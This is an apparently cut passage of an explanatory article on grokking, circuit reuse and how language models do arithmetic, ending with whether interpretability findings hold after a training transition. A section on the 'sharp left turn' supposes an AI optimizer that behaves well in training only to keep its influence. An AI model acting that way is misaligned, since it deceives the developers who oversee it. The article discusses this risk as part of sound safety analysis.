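The failure at the second hop is surprising in a weight-sharing network, because the same weights should be able to retrieve a fact at either hop. He and colleagues found that to overcome it, the networks needed either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts. So even the real circuit is not a general procedure for combining any two facts the network knows.

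He and colleagues did not search systematically for the conditions that produce fake grokking, so its frequency is unclear. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also reports that standard transformers tend to solve two-hop tasks by a shortcut instead of reasoning step by step. Correct answers to unseen questions are therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produced them.

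### Making the second hop reusable

He and colleagues limit their conclusions to weight-sharing transformers, because standard ones seemed unable to combine held-out facts. Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to differences in what the layers do. When a standard network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear formula reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, because there the upper layers have to look up another fact.

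To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the held-out facts, supplied as internal activations instead of ordinary symbols. The network then did much better on questions it had failed before, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

Weight sharing has a similar effect because it makes the two formats alike enough that the same lookup can work on both. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 with the activation its own symbol produces at layer 1. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0 in a standard network and 0.81 in one with weight sharing.

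Venuto and Venuto (2026) later found, in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, that standard transformers can reuse the second hop too. They changed only the training data, presenting each fact a second time with a placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Michelle, birth year". This put "Michelle" in the position that "wife" has in the two-hop question, where the network computes the bridge entity. After a delay, a standard eight-layer network answered every question about held-out facts correctly.

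When Venuto and Venuto used the new format only for the held-out facts, the network still failed on them. The familiar facts had to appear in that format too, probably because they connected it to the lookup that the network had learned from two-hop questions. When they removed those questions, the network couldn't answer new questions even about familiar facts.

These results come from a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations. In the original world of 2,000 entities, accuracy on held-out facts rose more slowly and was not yet perfect when training ended. Still, the experiment shows that architecture is not the only reason standard transformers fail, since the network can apply an existing lookup to additional facts if training presents them in a suitable form.

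### One strategy after another

Studies of in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input without changing its weights, provide more direct evidence of reuse. For *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third that the network had to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the matching character's label or recall the label from training.

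The network first learned to copy. It later switched to a mixed strategy, recalling which of the two labels in the input belonged to the third character. This strategy requires the correct label to be somewhere in the input, but the label need not be next to the matching character. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. Early in training, the network mostly gave the swapped label, but by the end it gave the label it had learned.

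Both strategies use layer 2 to find a label and copy it to the output. In the first strategy, layer 1 adds information about each character to the label that follows it, and layer 2 finds the label with the matching character. In the second, layer 1 heads attend to their own positions, and layer 2 finds the label that the network associates with the third character.

Singh and colleagues tested this account by swapping weights between checkpoints of the network. Replacing layer 2 with its final version hardly changed the behavior of any checkpoint after the initial plateau. When they instead fixed layer 1 and the embedding at an earlier version, the strategy stopped changing. The strategy therefore changed in layer 1, while layer 2 stayed in use. This is better evidence of reuse than the logit lens provides, because it shows that the same weights work in both circuits.

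The shared layer also helped the first strategy to form. On data that only copying could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time. With the final version of layer 2 from the main run, it learned quickly. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and describe it with a simple model. Its loss is

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

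The vectors a and d stand for the layer 1 parts of the first and second strategies, and b and c stand for the parts that both use. Stars mark the correct values. The sign ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are correct. The last term, with strength α, penalizes keeping both a and d.

In their simulation, a has 20 entries and d has 160, which makes the first strategy faster to learn. But the constant μ prevents the first strategy from bringing the loss to zero on its own. Training therefore first builds a, then shrinks it as d grows, and keeps b and c throughout. When μ = 0, the first strategy persists. This suggested that copying could be preserved in real networks by making it work as well as the alternative. Singh and colleagues made the matching character an exact copy of the third one, and the copying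 strategy persisted.

### Speed and capacity

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the speed of learning can determine which circuit forms in another prediction task. Their training sequences came from a fixed set of random rules, each specifying how likely each of ten symbols was to follow each other symbol. A generalizing circuit estimates these probabilities from what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence. A memorizing circuit identifies which training rule produced the sequence and recalls its probabilities.

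The networks memorized when the training set had fewer than about 94 rules, while with more rules the generalizing circuit formed first. Close to the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either memorized or formed the generalizing circuit first, with few cases in between. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other circuit.

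They tested the explanation by changing learning speeds. Slowing the learning of a component that the generalizing circuit needed, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by supplying the identity of the rule raised the threshold about tenfold.

With between 94 and about 7,000 rules, the networks generalized first but later drifted toward memorization, which gave a lower training loss. The upper limit is an extrapolation, and Gibson and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited capacity to store rules.

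In both circuits of this later transition, layer 1 attended to the previous symbol, which is necessary for tracking pairs of neighboring symbols. The circuits differed in layer 2, where the generalizing circuit picked out matching symbols and the memorizing circuit averaged over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues measured this overlap from attention patterns and did not swap weights between stages, so their evidence for reuse is weaker than Singh and colleagues'.

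### What decides between rebuilding and reuse

Modular addition looks more like rebuilding than any of these cases. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, early memorization did not depend on the key frequencies, whereas the final circuit uses them at every step. But the parts of a generalizing circuit may not be entirely new, since the memorizing solution already consisted of distorted waves in the grokking run that He and colleagues studied at p = 23. Swapping layers between stages, as Singh and colleagues did, could show how much of the old network the new circuit still uses.

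The difference most likely arises because some training tasks require the network to compute useful intermediate results before the generalizing circuit forms. A network learns the first hop of a two-hop question from single facts. The copying strategy requires a layer that finds and copies labels, and the later strategy can reuse that layer. An addition table has no such partial task, because the target in every example is the complete answer. This explanation also fits Du and colleagues' networks, which memorized wrong answers only after learning a rule.

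The second-hop experiments show that an intermediate result also has to be in a form that the rest of the network can use. Speed and efficiency help determine which circuit the network ends up using, but a fast or efficient circuit can consist of either existing or new parts.

These studies differ in task, architecture and what counts as memorization, so the explanation is tentative. Ye and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they removed the single facts from training and left only the two-hop questions. Their networks then had to learn both hops from those questions, and they still learned to answer new questions about familiar facts, but took much longer. An existing first hop was therefore helpful but not essential.

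## Do large language models grok, and do they add the same way?

Large language models, like the small networks, represent numbers partly as waves, mixed with other features, and add them on several circles at once. Researchers who followed one such model through training found that its way of doing arithmetic developed gradually and did not replace an earlier one. It is harder to say whether these models grok, because they see most of their training text only once.

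### How pretraining differs from the standard experiment

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that this often takes only about one pass through the data. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, had trained on each of its examples about 10,000 times by the time it generalized. In a single pass, each new batch of text works as a test because the model has not seen it before, so training loss and test loss stay close together and the gap that defines grokking can hardly open. An ability can still appear suddenly, as it did in the small networks that learned five-digit addition from fresh problems.

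A language model also learns many tasks in one pretraining run, including spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, some early and some late, whereas a modular addition network learns a single table. And researchers usually test the language model on something other than its training task, such as exam questions or coding problems. If scores on those questions improve long after the training loss has leveled off, this may be because the questions are harder than predicting text.

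### Circuits in between

Varma and colleagues say that test accuracy jumps sharply only if there are no circuits in between the memorizing and generalizing kinds. The reason follows from their earlier argument about parameter norm. Suppose again that storing one example takes weights whose squares add up to 1, that the full rule takes 900, and that there are 3,600 training examples. Now add two partial rules, one that takes 200 and covers half of all cases, and one that takes 500 and covers 80%. The network memorizes the training examples that its rule does not cover.

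| Mechanism | Sum of squared weights | Norm | Accuracy on unseen examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorize all 3,600 examples | 3,600 | 60 | 0% |
| First partial rule, memorize 1,800 | 2,000 | 45 | 50% |
| Second partial rule, memorize 720 | 1,220 | 35 | 80% |
| Full rule | 900 | 30 | 100% |

The solution in each row has a smaller weight norm than the one above it, so weight decay favors every step. Accuracy would rise in three smaller jumps at different times, and with a hundred partial rules the rise would look gradual. Without the partial rules, the full rule is the only solution with a smaller norm, and accuracy goes from 0 to 100% in one jump.

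Modular addition seems to have few useful partial rules, but language has many. Varma and colleagues add that efficiency is harder to define in a realistic model. In the small networks, it is a way to compare circuits that all get every training example right, and no circuit in a language model does that. Parameter norm may also matter less, because circuits in a large model compete for limited space in the activations and can interfere with one another.

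In a 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum instead conjectured that circuits in large models also tend to form abruptly, and that the loss curve looks smooth only because it sums many small jumps at different times. For example, if 1,000 circuits each lowered the loss by 0.001 at scattered times, the loss would fall by 1 without a visible step, whereas five circuits that each lowered it by 0.2 would produce visible steps.

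Nanda and Lieberum's main example from language models was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These heads form within a short stretch of training, and the model gets sharply better at using earlier text at the same time. But such a jump need not be grokking, since the model may not have memorized anything first. They also called this part of their post speculative.

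Both views predict a smooth total loss curve, but they differ on whether a single ability improves suddenly or gradually. A test therefore has to measure individual abilities or circuits often enough during training to tell which happens.

### When the data no longer fits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tie the start of generalization to the amount of data a model can store. They measure memorization by compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a suitable code can store that text in −log₂ p bits. The researchers compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns in the data:

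bits memorized = log₂ max(p_trained, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 1 in 2⁶⁰, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of the sentence. If the trained model gives the sentence no higher probability than the reference model, it has memorized nothing by this measure, even if it can produce the sentence word for word.

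To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. As the team added more sequences, the amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

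They then trained models on real text, using datasets of different sizes. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached a model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common, and they write that "grokking" begins at this point.

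Morris and colleagues compared separate models trained on increasing amounts of data, so their finding is not grokking in the sense of the OpenAI experiments, where the delay occurs within the training of one model. The small networks that grok also have more than enough capacity to memorize their training data. The roughly 3,830 answers in Nanda and colleagues' training set amount to about 26,000 bits. Their network has a little over 200,000 weights and could hold more than 150,000 bits even at the lower rate of 0.785 bits per weight, which Song and Ye measured in their own small networks by a similar method.

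The two studies fit together if a long delay requires data that the model can easily store. Song and Ye saw grokking only in networks with more capacity than the data needed. Morris and colleagues saw generalization without full memorization when the data was too large to store. Large language models train on far more text than they can store. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 (2024) could store about 3.6 gigabytes. According to Morris and colleagues, its training text takes up around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size without losing information, it would still be about 200 times the model's capacity.

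So a language model of this kind cannot first memorize its whole training set and then replace what it memorized with rules, though it can still memorize parts of the set. After carefully removing duplicates, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens, while models trained on large sets completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. Text that appears many times in the training data could behave more like the repeated examples in the small experiments.

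### Delayed gains during pretraining

Li and colleagues looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies of the model saved during pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained the model to follow instructions, then tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

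Scores on the questions began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many training texts from the same field. The model had to memorize more texts for mathematics and code than for the other two fields. The researchers did not find global grokking, in which the model memorizes most of the data together and later improves on most test questions together.

Li and colleagues therefore grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and test questions by when it began to answer them correctly every time, then matched groups with similar content. In all four mathematics pairs they plotted, accuracy rose well after the training loss had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking.

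The sorting itself accounts for some of this pattern. Even if each question became answerable at a random time unrelated to the training texts, a group of questions chosen for becoming answerable at about the same time would still show a sudden rise at that time. The length of the delay is more informative, but it is measured between two different tasks, predicting a text and answering a question about a related subject.

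"Memorized" is also a weaker claim here than in the small networks. A model can have a low loss on a text because it has learned general patterns, which would not count as memorization under Morris and colleagues' measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may settle before the model has seen some of the data. The delay therefore does not show that the model stored particular answers before it learned a rule.

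### Routes through the experts

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model that do not show up in the loss. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts that a text passes through form its pathway.

The team wrote each text's pathway as a list of experts. At every layer, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total. They counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one text's list into another's. For example, if one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 at some layer and another uses 3, 1 and 7, the lists differ there by one substitution.

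Early in pretraining, most texts took nearly the same route. The routes diverged while the model was memorizing and became more similar again afterward, although the training loss had stopped falling. The early layers changed most, and in the last layer the routes became more varied. A second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts that one text uses in neighboring layers, and it rose over the same period. (The printed formula for consistency gives lower values to smoother routes, but the reported results treat higher values as smoother.)

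Both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between routes and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. The correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. The two measures could be useful to developers because they can be calculated without a benchmark.

The correlations are limited evidence about mechanisms. They use only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise, so each comparison had fewer than ten points if the rise began after the first checkpoint. In a series that short, any two quantities that change steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. The route also shows which experts handle a text but not what they compute. Li and colleagues did not test whether the new routes caused the better answers, for instance by forcing a later model to use earlier routes. Their study supports the claim that the model reorganizes during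 pretraining, but not that an identified circuit takes over.

### Numbers on a helix

Addition allows a closer comparison, because researchers know how the small networks do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models using ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (2021) got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B (2023) got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) got 98.0%.

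They found that the models' activations for a number a are close to

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a fixed matrix. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each pair of waves places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, so the researchers call this a generalized helix.

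The most obvious difference from modular addition is that the language models' periods match the decimal system. A period of 10 gives the last digit, and a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. In modular addition, any frequency works and each network ends up with its own selection. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because they expected base 10 to matter, so that period is not independent evidence of the match. The straight line is also new. The size of a number matters in ordinary addition, whereas in modular addition numbers wrap around, so 112 and 0 are neighbors.

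To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for another number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the new correct answer. In GPT-J, copying the complete activations for the other number raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix alone, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about a number.

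In GPT-J, the addition proceeds in three stages:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems with only 1% of its neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages. Replacing the inputs to the active neurons with formulas made of waves and straight lines preserved about 75% of that performance.

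Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the second stage, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. This is the stage where the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in the small networks. The results therefore show that the models represent the sum on circles, but not how they compute it. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

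### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3.

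In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number or a particular remainder. No single neuron identifies 158, but more neurons raise its logit than that of any other candidate answer.

The researchers first found a circuit of attention heads and MLPs, then tested it by holding every other component at its average output over many arithmetic problems. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale from 0, for a model with every component held at its average, to 1, for the intact model. The score measures how high the correct answer's logit was compared with the highest logit, not how often the answer was right. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

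They then sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rules, and 91% fitted at least one. The test was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covered. Ablations provided stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where its rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not.

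The model's mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. More rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. Neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained an approximate copy of the model that replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features, many of them easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activations in the real model.

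"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. As in modular addition, combining partial answers that each fit many numbers leaves only one candidate.

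The model gets the last digit from features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for 6 + 9. It needs them because a single unit that adds up one input from each number, and responds exactly when the total is positive, cannot detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums use the same four inputs and so have the same positive combined total. The model therefore has to recognize particular combinations first and merge them afterward.

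In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the two pathways are largely separate.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in references to scientific journals. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model seems to have computed the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

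The model described its own method incorrectly. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the procedure taught in schools, carrying the 1. The team explains that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all subjects. Even for those prompts, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The two pathways are therefore well-supported parts of the mechanism, but there may be many others.

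### Adding months

A language model also faces problems that resemble modular addition. For example, "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers this question by adding in base 10. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months on a circle, so the model might have been expected to rotate around that circle, as the small networks do.

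They showed this by moving activations between problems. When they inserted the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they instead inserted the activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. The model's internal sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September.

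Some wrong answers came from the conversion step. When the model got a question about months wrong, the same test still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", the correct sum is 30.

The main computation takes place in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum as a position on its own circle. Goodfire's online explanation of the result, *a geometric calculator*, uses the example of 6 + 8. On the circle of 5, the two numbers are at positions 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle of 10, they are at 6 and 8, and their sum wraps around to 4. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on both of these circles but have different positions on the circle of 20.

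Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of mistakes with large numbers. Removing just the two neurons with a period of 2 made the model less certain whether the answer was odd or even, and its predictions spread to neighboring numbers.

These neurons can also multiply more directly than those in the small networks. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a curved function to one and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about the time of day, one neuron's first factor responded to hours that were multiples of five, and its second to offsets such as 6 and 11, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product was therefore large when the total left a remainder of 1. In questions about months, weekdays and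 hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one factor that responded to each number in this way, but none did in ordinary addition.

Feucht and colleagues still found the circle of months in the model, both where it reads "August" and in layers 22 to 25, when it prepares the answer. But the circle was absent at the position and layer where the addition takes place. So a circular representation alone does not show that a model calculates by rotating around that circle. The model was also surprisingly unable to do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, the task most like the one the small networks learn.

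### Waves or rules?

The studies disagree more about what to call the features than about the features themselves. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as following a simple rule or as having a period of 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is harder to describe with a few short waves, but the straight line and longer periods of the helix can indicate roughly how large a number is. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, and their only objection is that the waves are part of a larger mechanism.

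The explanations also cover different parts of the models' behavior, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Study | What the researchers isolated | How much it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 1% of GPT-J's neurons | 80% of problems completed; fitted formulas keep about 75% of that performance |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3 8B | 0.96 of the normalized logit; rules fit 91% of the top neurons |
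| Lindsey and colleagues | Features in a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of all prompts tried |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B | 86% accuracy if only these remain in the layer's MLP, against 95% normally |

None of these explanations matches the one for modular addition, where replacing all of the network's logits with five cosines improved its loss. Language models clearly also use periodic features and combine several circles that would each leave the answer ambiguous. But instead of one clean circuit, they use a mixture of exact and approximate features spread over many layers, and they keep some of their accuracy when researchers remove the neurons that matter most.

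Feucht and colleagues' results nevertheless suggest more order than "bag of heuristics" implies. The neurons they studied form groups with distinct periods, and the same groups add months, hours and plain numbers. This is the most detailed account of how a language model adds, but it describes one layer of one model. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that other models must do part of the addition differently, because some split a number into separate digits before processing it. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how the much stronger models of 2026 add.

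### Did the rules replace anything?

In the small networks, the generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000, the end of training.

The neurons that followed rules in the final model appeared gradually over this period. At each checkpoint, the rule neurons that also existed in the final model made up an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule neurons. The others slowly became less important. Removing 25 rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. If the model had started with a different mechanism, removing them should have done little harm at first. The researchers conclude that the rules emerged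 steadily and did not replace another mechanism.

An older method can also survive alongside a newer one. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identifies Texas as an intermediate step, as in the two-hop circuits of small transformers, but also uses a more direct route to Austin. They studied only the finished model, so they could not tell which route formed first.

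The Pythia result is evidence against a single late replacement, but the model could still have memorized common sums first and switched to rules before step 23,000. The result also does not distinguish between Varma and colleagues' view and Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture. The number of rule neurons could increase gradually because each rule strengthens slowly, or because many rules each form within a few hundred steps. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart are too widely spaced to show which happened.

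## Would findings made before the transition still hold after it?

Findings about a network's internals made during training can be out of date by the end of it. In modular addition, most of what researchers could have found at epoch 1,000 about how the network produces its answers no longer held at epoch 14,000. The change was well under way before it was visible in test accuracy. Some AI safety researchers fear a similar change in far more capable systems, where an outdated finding could mean that a safeguard has stopped working.

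### The safety argument

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, described a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point begin to generalize far beyond its training and master many fields at once, but that its alignment will not generalize with it. (A system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended.) The same general skills help with almost any task, and feedback from the world corrects bad reasoning, but Soares thinks nothing comparable pulls a system toward its developers' goals. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but humans did not make that their goal when they became far more capable.

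Soares's argument does not depend on grokking. A system's good behavior could fail to carry over even if every circuit survived, because the old circuits would operate in new situations. But Nanda and Lieberum's post on grokking led another AI safety writer to propose a specific mechanism. In this proposal, a system trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) until it has memorized the best action for every situation. If training also favors simplicity, it could then replace the memorized actions with an optimizer, a circuit that detects regularities in its environment and makes plans.

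The takeover could happen in steps. Suppose storing the right action for one situation takes one unit of complexity, the optimizer takes 300, and marking the situations where its plans match the stored actions takes another 50. If they match in only 100 situations, storing the actions is simpler. If they match in 400, using the optimizer there takes 350 units instead of 400, so a preference for simplicity favors the change.

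The danger in this scenario is that training selects the optimizer only for matching the memorized actions, so it could have any goals that lead to those actions during training. If it were much more capable than the task required, it might even work out how training selects it and behave well only to keep its influence.

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the modular addition study, replied that the grokking research does not provide a mechanism for this, because the setups that produce grokking differ substantially from language model training. Chan does think grokking hints at a more general pattern. Simple solutions that generalize often exist, but many parts of a network must work together to implement them. Weight decay and similar pressures favor these solutions once there is enough data.

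Chan's objection is strong for pretraining, because a large language model cannot memorize its whole training set. It is weaker for reinforcement learning on a limited set of tasks, which a system may repeat many times.

Experiments on modular addition can test a premise of the argument, that a new circuit would invalidate earlier findings about the network's internals. They can't test the claim about goals, because every circuit that solves the task gives the same answer to every pair of numbers, whereas two optimizers can act identically in training and differently afterward.

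### What an investigator would have found at epoch 1,000

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, epoch 1,000 falls in the memorization phase and cleanup ends at epoch 14,000. The researchers analyzed the finished network in much more detail than its earlier versions, so any account of what an investigator would have found at epoch 1,000 has to be inferred from the published curves.

| Finding at epoch 1,000 | Does it hold at epoch 14,000? |
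| --- | --- |
| Removing the five key frequencies does not hurt performance on training pairs | No. The answers depend on them |
| No small set of frequencies dominates the embedding or the output weights | No. A few frequencies dominate both |
| The MLP does most of the memorizing, and its weight matrices are larger than the others | In part. The network still needs the MLP, but for multiplying waves, and the matrices evened out by epoch 3,000 |
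| The network gets training pairs right and most unseen pairs wrong | Only for training pairs |
| Attention has to carry both numbers to the position of the equals sign | Yes |

The last finding still holds after the transition because it follows from the architecture, which training does not change. Most of the findings about what the network had learned do not hold, and the ablation result is the most misleading. An investigator who removed the waves of frequency 14 at epoch 1,000 would have seen no harm and could reasonably have concluded that they were not worth watching, although the finished network relies on them.

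Test accuracy stayed low throughout circuit formation, while the network shifted to using the key frequencies to compute its answers on training pairs. A researcher who planned to re-examine the network only when its abilities changed would therefore have relied on increasingly outdated findings for about 8,000 epochs.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication by an independent developer, documents a run with the same modulus, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, and includes a copy of the network from every 100th epoch. Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The network ended up with four frequencies, and the table shows what share of the embedding's variance each one accounted for. A circle counts as clean here if more than 90% of the signal in its plane follows the wave.

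| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at the jump | Final share | Clean circle by epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

If the variance were spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, each would have about 1.8%. At epoch 1,000, the four frequencies that dominate the finished network together had 12%, and only one of them, frequency 34, was far above the average. An investigator could have described the other 88% in detail at that point, but everything outside the four frequencies accounts for only 8% of the variance in the finished network.

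### What would have changed by epoch 9,000

Most findings about the mechanism made at epoch 9,000 would have held after the transition. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss had almost finished rising by then, so ablations would have shown that the network's answers on training pairs depended on the key frequencies. A few frequencies already stood out in the embedding. Keeping only those frequencies in the logits should have lowered the loss on unseen pairs, which would have indicated that the network contained a better rule than its test accuracy suggested.

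Two other findings would no longer hold after the transition: that the network cannot answer most unseen pairs, and that the part of the logits outside the key frequencies has a large effect. At epoch 9,000 that part still outweighed the correct answer on unseen pairs, but removing it from the finished network makes almost no difference.

Internal and behavioral findings therefore went out of date at different times. The network's answers were much the same at epochs 1,000 and 9,000, although by epoch 9,000 it produced many of them in a new way. Between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, its answers to unseen pairs changed greatly, while the mechanism behind them mostly grew stronger as the competing memorizing circuit faded.

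Some details were still unsettled at epoch 9,000 in 575-lab's run, when only two of the four circles were clean. Frequency 6 had a share of 2.8%, which fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% at epoch 12,000, after the jump in test accuracy, and then faded too. A list of the network's frequencies made after it generalized could therefore still have been wrong. From epoch 15,000 until training ended at epoch 40,000, the embedding changed only by noise.

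An earlier run by 575-lab used the same settings, random seed and training data, but kept frequency 6 and ended up with five frequencies. The developer attributes the difference to the graphics processor, which does not always add numbers in the same order and so produces tiny rounding differences that grow over 40,000 steps. An investigator could not have predicted which frequencies would survive from the settings, seed and data alone.

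### Which attention heads matter

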